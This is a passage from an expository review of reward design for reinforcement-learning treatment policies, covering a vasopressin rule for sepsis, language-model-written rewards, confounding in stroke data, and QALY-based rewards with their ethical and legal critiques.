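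The study covered 14,453 patients in 232 American hospitals and derived the rule from the data of 3,608 of these patients. Among the 10,217 patients from outside hospitals, the rule advised vasopressin for 87%, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also advised starting vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis were about half as high, and the use of ventilators did not differ.

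Part of the reward would favour vasopressin whether or not it helped patients, because the drug directly raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, and both count in the reward. A lower norepinephrine dose can also reduce the SOFA score. The estimated advantage over doctors was largest on the norepinephrine component, but it was nearly as large on deaths.

The narrow choice of actions may matter too. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its choices. A program that can only start vasopressin may make the same error, and 87% is very high for a second-line drug.

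Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their choices. The results were no longer statistically significant when they gave every component of the reward the same weight, or when they used 2-hour steps. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, and its confidence interval (0.79 to 1.11) included the possibility of no effect. Losing significance does not show that a result is false, but these checks make it hard to treat the rule as a discovery about vasopressin that any sensible reward would have produced.

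Patients whose doctors agreed with the rule may also have differed in other ways from those whose doctors did not. The records did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if patients with it were a little more than 45% more likely to die, and patients without it were more likely by the same margin to have doctors who agreed with the rule. Two tests designed to expose such bias found none. Even so, an observational study can show only that agreement with the rule and survival went together. It gives good grounds for a randomised trial, which the researchers say must come before the rule is used at the bedside.

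### Letting a language model write the reward

Choosing the signs and weights by hand is slow, and the choices are hard to defend. *medR* uses a language model instead. The researchers first give it statistics about each available measurement, including how often it is missing and how closely it tracks death and treatment. The model picks the important measurements several times, the researchers keep those it picks more than half the time, and clinicians check the list. The model then writes a set of candidate reward functions as code.

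Each candidate has the same basic form:

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

The potential Φ is higher when measurements are closer to normal, gives less weight to old readings, and shrinks as the stay goes on. C(a) is a penalty for more intensive treatment, and λ sets its weight.

The researchers score each candidate on old records in three ways. The first measures how closely a patient's total reward tracks survival and a stable SOFA score. The second is higher for candidates that give lower rewards when the data are out of date. The third measures how closely the reward tracks improvement in the patient's readings after subtracting a penalty for the dose. The researchers then discard any candidate if another does better on one score and at least as well on the others. From those left, they choose the one closest to a hypothetical candidate with the best value on all three scores.

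Deaths affect this selection but not the reward itself. *medR* defends this on the grounds that death is too noisy a signal to learn from, and that a potential rewards improvement instead of paying the program to keep a patient stable. But the telescoping sum has an awkward consequence here. Ng, Harada and Russell added potentials to a reward that already expressed the goal. When a potential is the whole reward apart from treatment costs, the return comes to

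γᵀΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) − total discounted treatment costs

Only the patient's condition at the end of the record counts, and it counts for less in a long stay because the potential shrinks. A patient who was stable for three days and then collapsed contributes no more than one who was unstable throughout and ended with the same readings. If the potential has shrunk almost to nothing by the end, the surest way to a higher return is to give less treatment.

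The researchers tested the method on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. On sepsis, the best *medR* policy had an estimated value of −12.4, compared with −54.5 for doctors and −45.3 for a policy trained on survival alone. They calculated these values with a reward written by another language model, so the comparison does not show how many patients would have lived. On dialysis, with only 857 patients, the *medR* and survival-only policies had nearly equal values (−34.7 and −35.0), with very wide margins of error.

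Another weakness of the first selection score is that a reward can track survival closely while containing almost no information about treatment, because patients who arrive in better condition have better readings and survive more often.

### Rewards that record how ill the patient was

Rhee calls this problem "reward-embedded confounding" and has examined it in the most detail, in the study of 44,894 stroke patients where the apparent gain disappeared after correction. The final reward was based on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). It subtracted one sixth of a point for each point on the scale and another 0.3 for a death, and added 0.1 if the patient had at most very slight problems. A second version also subtracted 0.2 if the patient deteriorated within 72 hours.

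Most of that reward was predictable before treatment began, since a model using only pre-treatment information explained 70% of the variation in disability three months later. Rhee subtracted these predictions from the actual outcomes, first for disability alone and then for early deterioration as well. The table gives the estimated advantage of the learned policy over doctors under each reward.

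| Reward | Advantage over doctors | p |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at 3 months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with penalty for deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability corrected | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability corrected, deterioration uncorrected | −0.0065 | not stated |
| Both corrected | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at 1 year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at 1 year, corrected | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

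Adding the deterioration penalty, a typical intermediate reward, made the false signal stronger. Severe strokes lead to both early deterioration and later disability, so the penalty largely repeated information about severity already in the final reward. Correcting the final reward but not the penalty made the policy look worse than the doctors.

In principle, the correction should not have changed the advantage. A prediction made before treatment is the same whatever the policy does, so subtracting it shifts every policy's return equally, just as the starting potential does. The large change in the advantage suggests that the original estimate had failed to separate the effect of treatment from the effect of severity. One possible reason is that the prediction model used 743 facts about each patient and the policy used only 421.

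The three-month comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the correction, because the corrected reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a near-complete recovery. The one-year comparison, in 35,744 patients, does not have this flaw. Rhee replaced a single average for all patients with a prediction for each patient, and an advantage that had looked highly significant disappeared.

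The E-value, the usual check for hidden bias, would not have caught the problem. It estimates how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to explain away a result, and severity was in the data. Rhee obtained an approximate E-value of 18.37 for the reward with the deterioration penalty, which looks very reassuring next to the 1.46 in OVISS but does not rule out bias from severity.

The full study compared 14 reward designs and five families of learning algorithm. Under a common reward, no family showed a convincing advantage over doctors. Rhee tried the correction on only one algorithm, so its effect on the others is unknown. The problem offered little scope for learning a sequence of decisions, because each patient had only two steps and 98.3% of the recorded information did not change between them. Doctors in these specialist hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which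 left less room for improvement than there might be elsewhere.

A simpler statistical method, without reinforcement learning, gave a similar result. The same correction reduced the apparent benefit of prescribing statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) by 75%, and by 90% among the 9,900 patients who could plausibly have been either prescribed statins or not.

Even with a perfect correction for severity, disability might be the wrong outcome to reward. Clot-preventing drugs mainly prevent another stroke and do little to restore lost function, so three-month disability is a weak measure of whether they work. Rhee therefore also looked at new strokes caused by clots and, among 32,583 patients, found no significant reduction with any of the treatments compared.

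## How quality-adjusted life years are built and used as a reward

A reward based on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) distinguishes between survivors in good and poor health, which a reward for survival does not. The number of QALYs is the years a patient lives multiplied by a quality weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Suppose one treatment gives a patient 10 years with a weight of 0.8, and another gives 9 years with a weight of 0.95. The first yields 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 QALYs and the second 9 × 0.95 = 8.55, so the second counts as the better result even though the patient lives a year less.

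Health economists developed quality-adjusted life years for officials who have to divide limited money between competing health programmes (Weinstein, Torrance and McGuire, *QALYs*, 2009). A designer who uses the measure as a reward applies it to a different task, choosing treatments for one patient at a time.

### Where the weights come from

Economists get quality weights by asking people to make hypothetical choices. *The QALY at 50* traces the main methods to two papers from 1970.

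In the standard gamble, a person imagines living for 10 years with chronic back pain. A treatment would either give them those 10 years in full health or kill them at once. The interviewer varies the chance of success until the person finds taking the treatment and living with the pain equally good. If that happens at 85%, the weight for back pain is 0.85, because full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the gamble is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.

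In the time trade-off, a person compares 10 years with back pain to a shorter life in full health, where both outcomes are certain. If 8 healthy years seem just as good, the weight is 8/10, or 0.8.

Neither method works for a state that people consider worse than being dead, since they would choose immediate death over any time in it. Researchers therefore add healthy years that the person can give up. Suppose someone is indifferent between 6 years in full health and a longer life with 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the bad state. Then the bad state's weight w satisfies 10 + 10w = 6, so w = −0.4.

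QALYs are calculated by multiplying quality by time, as Miyamoto and Eraker proposed in *A Multiplicative Model of the Utility of Survival Duration and Health Quality*. A health state with a negative weight therefore lowers the total more the longer it lasts, and five years at −0.4 come to −2 QALYs. Under a QALY reward, a policy can raise its return by letting a patient in such a state die sooner. The patient may want this, but the weight usually reflects other people's judgment of the state.

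Interviewing every patient in this way would be impractical, so most studies use a questionnaire. The best known is the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels of severity for each, which makes 3,125 possible combinations. A formula called a value set turns each combination into a weight. To build one, researchers ask a sample of the public to value some combinations, then estimate the rest with a statistical model.

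Britain has just changed its value set. The new one rests on time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults. Since 27 August 2026 it has been the standard for adults at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, scored the same answers from 7,169 adults in several ways:

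| Value set | Lowest possible weight | Average weight | People below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UK set | −0.567 | 0.891 | 1.2% |
| England set of 2018 | −0.285 | 0.885 | 0.7% |
| UK set from the 1990s, by NICE's former conversion | −0.594 | 0.833 | 1.4% |

The two newer sets give almost the same average overall but differ for the sickest people. Among those who rated their health as very bad, the average was 0.243 with the new UK set and 0.313 with the England set, mainly because the two sets score pain differently.

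Such differences can change which treatments look worthwhile. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced the 1990s set with the new one in 39 past decisions on medicines, the cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs. It rose by a median of 59% for drugs that relieve other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, without extending life. Since the costs had not changed, a rise of 59% means that the estimated health gain shrank by about 37%. Even with the same patients and drugs, a program that maximised QALYs would probably shift towards extending life and away from relieving symptoms.

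### When QALYs match a person's preferences

In 1980, Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein worked out when maximizing QALYs matches a person's own preferences. Their paper, *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, was about patients with heart or kidney disease whose best treatment might depend on how they weigh length of life against quality. They assumed that a person follows the classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty and that the person's health stays the same until death. They also added three conditions.

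Utility independence means that a person's choices between gambles on quality of life do not depend on how long they will live, and their choices between gambles on length of life do not depend on their health. Under this condition, someone who would accept a 15% risk of death to cure back pain with 10 years to live should accept the same risk with 30 years to live. But a parent of a young child might refuse the risk with 10 years left, to see the child grow up, and accept it with 30. States worse than death also break the condition, because a person who wants as many healthy years as possible will want as few years as possible in such a state.

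Constant proportional trade-off means that a person would give up the same fraction of their remaining life for better health, however long that life is. Someone who would give up 2 years out of 10 should give up 6 out of 30, or 18 days out of three months. This may not hold when people have little time left. In *The Validity of QALYs*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson cite studies in which people offered only a short survival time refused to give up any of it.

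Risk neutrality over life years means that only the average number of years matters. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent between 10 years for certain and a coin toss between 20 years and immediate death. Most people would take the 10 years. The patient in the earlier example, who prefers a certain 12 months to an even chance of 30 months or 1 month, is not risk-neutral either.

Attitudes to risk can also explain why the standard gamble and the time trade-off gave different weights for back pain. If a person meets the other two conditions but is not risk neutral, T years in a state are worth (T × w)ʳ, where w is the time trade-off weight and r describes the person's attitude to risk. The standard gamble then gives a weight of wʳ. Someone with a time trade-off weight of 0.8 and a standard gamble weight of 0.85 has an r of about 0.73. An r below 1 means that the person dislikes gambling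 with years of life.

Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested the first two conditions on 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam, who valued states of back pain and rheumatism over different lengths of life. Only 23% of the students gave answers that fitted constant proportional trade-off exactly, 13% did so for utility independence, and 6% met both conditions. Because the students had never faced such questions, the researchers had let them mark a range of values between which they found it hard to choose. Allowing for this imprecision raised the figures to as much as 90% for constant proportional trade-off and about 76% for utility independence. These are upper estimates, because a student who was unsure about everything would pass easily. Across the whole group, constant proportional trade-off held approximately, but the evidence for utility independence was much weaker.

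Risk neutrality turns out to matter most. Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that it implies the other two conditions, given one assumption that nobody is likely to dispute: with no time left to live, all states of health are equally good. The proof is short. If a person is risk neutral in every state of health, the value of T years in state Q must lie on a straight line:

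U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) × T

When T is zero, all states have the same value, so C(Q) is the same for every state. Subtracting this constant from every value changes no preferences and leaves the QALY formula, U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T, with V(Q) as the quality weight. Since studies generally find that people are not risk neutral, Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that QALYs are at best an approximation.

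They also point out that discounting makes the approximation more realistic. If each year counts 0.97 times as much as the year before, 10 certain years are worth 8.75 discounted years, while an even chance of 20 years or immediate death is worth 7.60. A person who maximises discounted years would therefore choose the 10 certain years, as most people would.

### Adding up over time

A patient's health usually changes over the years. To handle this, economists make a further assumption, that the values of separate periods can simply be added together. Bleichrodt and colleagues mention one practical reason for it, which is that it allows the use of Markov models. The total then becomes

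QALYs = Σₜ γᵗ × q(sₜ) × Δ

where q(sₜ) is the quality weight of the patient's state at step t, Δ is the length of the step in years, and γ is the discount factor. This is the return of a reinforcement learning program whose reward at each step is q(sₜ) × Δ. Three years with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 2.3 QALYs, or 2.23 with a discount factor of 0.97.

The QALY seems well suited to use as a reward because the program receives it at every step instead of only at the end. The designer also doesn't have to invent a penalty for death, since death stops the rewards and the patient loses the QALYs they would otherwise have had. But adding up the years means that a year of pain counts the same after ten good years as after ten bad ones, unless the state includes the patient's history, as in the chemotherapy example, and the weights depend on that history.

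Economists also choose their discount factors on different grounds from the designers of sepsis systems, basing them on how much future health should count. The usual American rate is 3% a year, and NICE has long used 3.5%, which correspond to yearly factors of about 0.97 and 0.966. At 0.97, a healthy year 30 years ahead counts for 0.40 of a healthy year now. The AI Clinician used a factor of 0.99 for every 4 hours, which would leave a benefit one year away with less than a billionth of its value. Matching the 3% annual rate with 4-hour steps would require a factor of about 0.999986.

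### Treatment models with a QALY reward

Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to treat high blood pressure in simulated patients, who represent 16.72 million Americans aged 50 to 54 who have never had a heart attack or stroke. Each year the program chooses one of 21 combinations of up to five drugs, each at a half or standard dose. The reward is the quality weight for the patient's health that year minus a penalty, or disutility, for the burden of taking medication. The penalty is 0.001 for a half dose and 0.002 for a standard dose. The discount factor is 0.97.

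The penalty is small, but so is the yearly benefit of a blood pressure drug. In this model, one standard dose reduces the risk of a heart attack by 13% and of a stroke by 21%. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance of a heart attack or stroke in a year, and 70% of these events are heart attacks. The drug would prevent about 0.9 heart attacks and 0.6 strokes a year, while the penalty would subtract 2 QALYs from the group's total. Treatment therefore raises the return only if patients would lose, on average, more than about 1.3 QALYs from each event it prevents. For patients with half the risk, the threshold is about 2.6 QALYs.

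Oh, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal treatment recommendations for diabetes patients using the Markov decision process*, put money into the reward as well. Their model uses South Korean insurance records to choose between single drugs and combinations for type 2 diabetes. The reward is

R = W × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)(1 − d₄) − C

where W is the amount society is willing to pay for one QALY, C is the cost of the drugs, and each d is a loss of quality:

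| Reason for the loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Chronic complication, such as eye or kidney disease | 0.105 |
| Acute complication, such as a heart attack or very low blood sugar | 0.052 |
| High score on a diabetes risk scale | 0.071 |
| Diabetes for 1–4, 5–8 or 9–11 years | 0.081, 0.095 or 0.108 |

A high-risk patient who has had diabetes for six years and has a chronic complication gets a weight of 0.895 × 0.929 × 0.905, or about 0.75. Without the complication, the weight would be 0.84. Because the model multiplies these factors, the weight cannot fall below zero, so the model cannot represent a state worse than death.

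The choice of W can determine which drug the program recommends. In Britain, NICE's threshold plays a similar role. It rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000 in April 2026, according to Building Better Healthcare's *NICE hikes cost-effectiveness threshold for new NHS drugs* (2025). Suppose a drug reduces this patient's chance of having the complication next year by five percentage points. The benefit in that year alone is worth £110 at the bottom of the new range and £154 at the top. If the drug costs £130 more than the alternative, the program would reject it at the bottom of the range and recommend it at the top.

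Oh and colleagues had to take most of the reward's inputs from other sources. The losses for years with diabetes come from a Swedish study of people who developed the disease between the ages of 15 and 34, while the Korean patients were about 60 on average. The drug prices are from the United States. None of the model's 72 states is death, so the reward cannot include years of life lost, although QALYs measure both length and quality of life.

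Patients whose prescriptions mostly matched the model's advice developed complications later than other patients, by 0.93 years for men and 0.88 years for women. The model tends to recommend a single drug for patients in better condition, so the patients who matched its advice may have been less ill to begin with, as in the AI Clinician's results. Oh and colleagues nevertheless regard the delay in complications as proof that the advice works.

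*A Markov Decision Process Model to Guide Treatment of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms* (Mattila, Siika and colleagues, 2016) uses a much simpler reward. The reward for each year is an average quality weight for the patient's age if he is alive, and zero if he is dead. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst, and surgeons usually operate on one in the abdomen once it is 55 mm wide. Under the model's policy, younger patients have surgery while their aneurysms are still small. Randomised trials had found lower mortality when surgeons waited for 55 mm, though the trials were too small to give separate results by age.

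This reward favours surgery in two ways. It gives a patient recovering from a major operation the same weight as one who has not had surgery, although three months at a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8 would reduce the total by 0.075 QALYs. It also does not discount later years, although the danger of surgery is immediate and much of the benefit comes years later. Mattila and colleagues say it is "not at all obvious" how to set the weights. They checked their policy against 1,000 variations in the risk of a burst aneurysm, but kept the weights fixed in that check.

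### How much a daily pill matters

A medication penalty of 0.002 QALYs a year equals the loss of just under three minutes of healthy life a day. Over 30 years, the total is 0.06 QALYs, or about 22 days. If the drug's benefits are worth 0.05 QALYs, the program will leave the patient untreated. With a penalty of 0.001, the total falls to 0.03 and the program will prescribe the drug.

With discounting, the comparison depends on when the gain comes. At a discount factor of 0.97 a year, taking the pills for 30 years loses about 0.04 QALYs. A gain of 0.05 QALYs would outweigh that loss if it came at the start, but preventive drugs mostly help later. If the whole gain came after 30 years, it would be worth only 0.02 QALYs.

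Probably no one could measure the penalty accurately enough. In a time trade-off over 10 years, a person would have to say whether avoiding the pill is worth 7 days of life or less than 4. In a standard gamble, a weight of 0.998 means accepting a 1 in 500 chance of immediate death to avoid the pill, which many people who dislike pills would surely refuse. The students in Bleichrodt and Johannesson's experiment struggled to give exact answers about states far worse than taking a pill. People also differ, so a single penalty will lead to too little treatment for those who do not mind pills and too much for those who hate them.

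Designers can at least check how much the results depend on the size of the penalty for taking a drug. Mason (2012), in *Markov Decision Processes and Approximate Dynamic Programming Methods for Optimal Treatment Design*, modelled when people with type 2 diabetes should start drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol. The model assumes that patients take a drug for life once they start it, so a patient who starts early incurs the penalty for decades. Mason repeated the analysis with penalties 50% lower, 50% higher and five times higher, and also varied the value of a QALY from $100,000 to $1 billion. At $1 billion, the cost of treatment hardly matters.

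### What patient records leave out

To reward a program with patients' actual QALYs, a designer would need to know how each patient's quality of life changed over time and when the patient died. Medical records seldom contain either. They list diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but rarely show whether the patient can get dressed without help or is in pain most days. Surveys do collect such information, but the one Cheng and colleagues used covered each person only once and left out people in care homes. It can supply an average quality-of-life weight for a 70-year-old, but it cannot show what a drug did for a particular person.

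Modellers usually give everyone with the same diagnosis a similar quality-of-life weight, which can hide a treatment's benefits. For example, the health categories in Chen and Marrero's model do not separate mild strokes from severe ones, so a drug that made strokes milder but not rarer would not increase the reward.

Oh and colleagues had 11 years of records, which is long for this field but much shorter than most patients' lives with diabetes, so the missing years have to be simulated. Van der Zwan (2021), in *Personalizing Stool-based Screening of Colorectal Cancer Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to decide how often to test people for bowel cancer, with QALYs and costs as two separate rewards. An early growth usually takes about ten years to become cancer, so the benefit of a test can come many years later. The programs learned from a simulator that models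 tumour growth, treatment and death in invented people, and the QALYs they earned depend on its assumptions about all three.

Some registries record more of the data a QALY reward needs. The Korean stroke registry that Rhee used recorded patients' disability after three months and after a year, and a designer could assign a quality weight to each grade of disability. The reward for the first year would then be based on measured outcomes, but a model would still have to estimate QALYs for the rest of the patient's life.

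## Whether quality-adjusted life years are the right thing to maximise

Even if a program knew exactly how many QALYs each treatment would bring each patient, it would still be an ethical question whether to maximise them. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A reward should represent how good the outcomes of treatment are.
2. QALYs represent how good an outcome is for one person.
3. One person's QALYs count the same as another's.
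4. So the best policy is the one with the highest expected total of QALYs.

The last step does not quite follow from the others. It also assumes that an average is the right way to deal with uncertainty.

### What patients want besides health

Some genetic tests for incurable diseases would not change anyone's treatment, and bad news could make a patient anxious. If the anxiety lowers the patient's quality weight by 0.05 for two years, the patient loses 0.1 QALYs. A program with a QALY reward will not offer such a test unless good news brings other patients enough relief to make up for this loss. Many people would still want to know the result, so that they could decide whether to have children or how to spend their remaining healthy years.

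QALYs also leave out whether doctors listened to a patient or respected a refusal. *Quality-adjusted Life Years* (2025), a critique from the American think tank American Action Forum, adds that they omit effects on other people, such as a carer's ability to work. The U.S. Code directly protects patients' choices. Its section *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research* bars Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people, from using such research to stop patients choosing a treatment based on how they themselves weigh a longer life against the risk of disability.

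Defenders of QALYs can accept all this and still insist that quality of life has to count. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of drugs in the United States, argues that throwing out quality measures means rejecting what patients have learned from living with illness. A hospital can also require a patient's consent regardless of how many QALYs a treatment would add. This is a good defence of QALYs as a measure of health, but requiring consent regardless of QALYs means accepting that they should not be the whole reward.

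### Whose weights count

Most quality weights come from the general public. *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, from the health economics society ISPOR, argues that there is no evidence that nondisabled people can accurately report what disabled people experience. People who have a condition often rate life with it higher than people who only imagine having it, partly because those who have it adapt.

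Using patients' own ratings does not always favour patients. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6, while people who have had it for years give it 0.8. If full health is 1, each year free of the condition adds 0.4 quality-adjusted life years by the public's rating but only 0.2 by the patients', so a treatment that cures it looks half as valuable when patients' ratings are used.

| Treatment | QALYs with the public's weight | QALYs with patients' weight |
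|---|---|---|
| Saves a life for 20 years, condition unchanged | 12 | 16 |
| Cures the condition for 20 years | 8 | 4 |

Using the patients' weight makes saving their lives look more valuable but halves the value of a cure. A commenter raised a similar worry about undervalued treatments during consultation on *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services. The department agreed that it should not require patients' weights, and took no position on which method is best.

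The usual argument for using the public's weights is that taxpayers fund the service, so their values should guide its spending. This is reasonable for a national budget but much less so for one person's operation, where it is hard to see why strangers' fear of using a wheelchair should matter more than the view of someone who uses one.

Patients' ratings of their own condition can change over time. Someone paralysed last week may rate the condition far lower than they will in a year. A program that weighted their life years by this week's rating would undervalue keeping them alive, but using next year's rating would overrule what they are saying now. Better questionnaires would not settle which rating to use.

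### Two patients and one treatment

In the 1980s the philosopher John Harris raised the best-known objection to counting everyone's QALYs equally. Suppose two 50-year-olds will die within days without a treatment that would give either of them 20 more years, and there is only enough for one. The first has a quality weight of 0.9. The second has been disabled since birth and has a weight of 0.6. Treating the first yields 18 QALYs and treating the second yields 12, so a program that maximises QALYs saves the first. It would do so even if the treatment worked only 70% of the time for the first patient and always for the second (12.6 expected QALYs against 12).

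Harris called this double jeopardy, because the second patient has the bad luck to be disabled and then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment as a result. The US National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, likewise objects that extending the lives of disabled and chronically ill people is valued less when benefits are measured in QALYs.

The economist Alan Williams, a leading British advocate of QALYs, accepted Harris's arithmetic and defended the result. He replied that any way of sharing out scarce treatment leaves someone worse off, and that if a health service ignores quality of life, the patients who would have gained more lose out.

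Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) defend QALYs differently, arguing that they do not disadvantage disabled people in general. They compared disabled and nondisabled patients in five theoretical scenarios, then looked at 11 published analyses of treatments for chronic conditions such as arthritis and diabetes. In nine, the disabled group gained more QALYs or the treatment was better value for them. This makes sense because a patient who starts at 0.5 has more room to improve than one who starts at 0.9. But Harris's patients gain years of life without any improvement in quality, so the gap between 18 and 12 QALYs remains for them.

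Several proposals change the calculation instead. The table applies three of them to the same two patients.

| Rule | Patient with weight 0.9 | Patient with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QALYs | 18 | 12 |
| Equal-value life years, each worth 0.9 | 18 | 18 |
| QALYs with a severity weight of 1.7 for both | 30.6 | 20.4 |
| QALYs with an extra weight of 1.6 for the second patient's fewer healthy years | 18 | 19.2 |

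Equal-value life years give every added year the same value, whatever the patient's health. ICER reports this measure alongside QALYs, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Tuft’s Joshua Cohen Talks About Quality-Adjusted Life Years*. It removes Harris's problem completely but ignores any improvement in the quality of the added years. If another treatment gave the second patient the same 20 years and raised the weight from 0.6 to 0.8, it would yield 16 QALYs instead of 12. Both treatments would score 18 in equal-value life years, so a program maximising that measure would not favour the better one. The measure would also count extra years in a state the patient considers worse than death as a gain.

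The American disability-rights organisation DREDF argues in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that using QALYs is discriminatory even when equal-value life years are reported beside them.

Severity weights make QALYs count for more when an illness takes away a large part of a person's healthy future. NICE introduced them in 2022, with weights of 1.2 and 1.7. The 1.7 weight applies when patients on current treatment lose at least 95% of the QALYs that people of their age and sex could otherwise expect, or at least 18 QALYs. Both of Harris's patients are about to lose nearly all their expected QALYs, so both get 1.7 and the first still ranks higher. Severity weights can help disabled people when the treatment is for the disability itself, but this leaves people with milder illnesses worse off and reduces total health.

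Williams later proposed giving extra weight to people who have not had their "fair innings", a normal lifetime's share of healthy years. By age 50, the first patient has had about 45 QALYs and the second about 30, so the second patient's QALYs would get extra weight, and a weight above 1.5 would reverse the choice. The proposal abandons the principle that everyone's QALYs count equally, and it disadvantages older people. It would also do very little for someone who became disabled at 49, because they have had almost as many healthy years as the first patient.

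The difficulty arises because QALYs multiply quality by time. To value the cure of a disability, the scale has to rate life with the disability below life without it, and multiplying then makes each year with the disability count for less. The National Council on Disability lists an alternative, health years in total, which adds gains in length of life to gains in quality. Saving either patient would then count as 20, and the treatment that also raised the second patient's weight to 0.8 would count as 24. But a year of life counts in full however bad it is, so a program could add years of severe pain and treat them as a success. That seems to me a worse fault in a reward function than in a report that people read, so anyone using this measure would need some other way to let a patient stop treatment.

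### Averages and unlucky patients

Maximising the expected total assumes that people are risk neutral, and most are not. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, replace the average with a quantile. The 0.2 quantile of the return is the level that a patient has at least an 80% chance of reaching. In the earlier choice between a certain 12 months and an even chance of 30 months or 1, the gamble has the higher average. It also has the higher 0.8 quantile (30 against 12), but the certain option has the higher 0.2 quantile (12 against 1).

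Li and colleagues applied this to the question of when women with HIV should start antiretroviral drugs. In their model the drugs protect the immune system but raise the risk of heart disease. Every six months the program either waits or starts lifelong treatment, and the reward is the QALYs lived in that period. The state is the woman's age, her time on treatment and her CD4 count, a measure of immune strength that falls as the disease advances. They ran the program with the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 quantiles. According to the model, a cautious 60-year-old with a CD4 count of 200 should wait, while a woman of the same age and count who is more willing to take risks should start.

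The two women have the same quality weights and the same chances, and differ only in their attitudes to risk. The example is not a guide to treating HIV, since the World Health Organization has recommended treatment at any CD4 count since 2015.

The example also gives some support for maximising the average. Li and colleagues simulated 50,000 courses for a 20-year-old under the policy that maximises average QALYs, then compared the results with the best achievable at each quantile. They found more room for improvement at the high quantiles. Maximising the average would therefore suit this patient fairly well if they were cautious, but less well if they were willing to gamble.

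Maximising a quantile can lead a program to treat two patients of the same age and in the same condition differently because one reached that condition by improving and the other by getting worse. Suppose the program aims at the 0.2 quantile, and a patient is equally likely to get better or worse. It might then aim at the 0.1 quantile if the patient improves and the 0.3 quantile if not, since these average 0.2. This makes it less cautious after bad luck. A quantile also doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. If the 0.2 quantile is 10 QALYs, it stays at 10 whether the unluckiest tenth of patients get 5 QALYs or none. Li and colleagues show that their method can instead maximise the average of the worst cases, which avoids this second problem.

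A health service has a good reason to prefer the ordinary average. It treats so many people that good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the total is close to what it expected. This reason does not apply to a program choosing one patient's treatment, because that patient has only one life.

### Limits in American law

American law restricts some uses of QALYs but does not ban the measure. Since 2010, federal law has barred Medicare from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. When Medicare uses federally funded research comparing treatments, it may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. It may still compare how well different treatments extend such a person's life.

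Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024) notes that the Inflation Reduction Act, which lets Medicare negotiate drug prices, also restricts the use of QALYs. In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211–208 for a wider ban. Its sponsors had to start again in the next Congress with the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would cover all federal health programmes. OurCongress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee.

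The 2024 HHS rule matters more for treatment software, because it applies to any organisation that receives the department's money, including most hospitals. Hospitals may not refuse a disabled person care, or reduce their chance of getting it, by using a tool that gives less value to prolonging their life because of their disability. The rule still allows researchers to calculate QALYs and organisations to count improvements in quality of life.

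HHS also rejected two of the defences described above. Some commenters argued that QALYs cannot be discriminatory because they often value a treatment more highly than life years alone would. The department answered that adding value for better quality of life does not excuse discounting the value of survival, even if the addition is larger than the discount. Another commenter said that QALYs are only one step in a decision, and the department replied that one step can still be discriminatory.

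In September 2026 a federal judge struck down the parts of the rule on community living, but DREDF reports that the order leaves the rest in force. HHS has said it plans to reconsider the rule, so the limits on valuing treatments could still change.

### NICE and its committees

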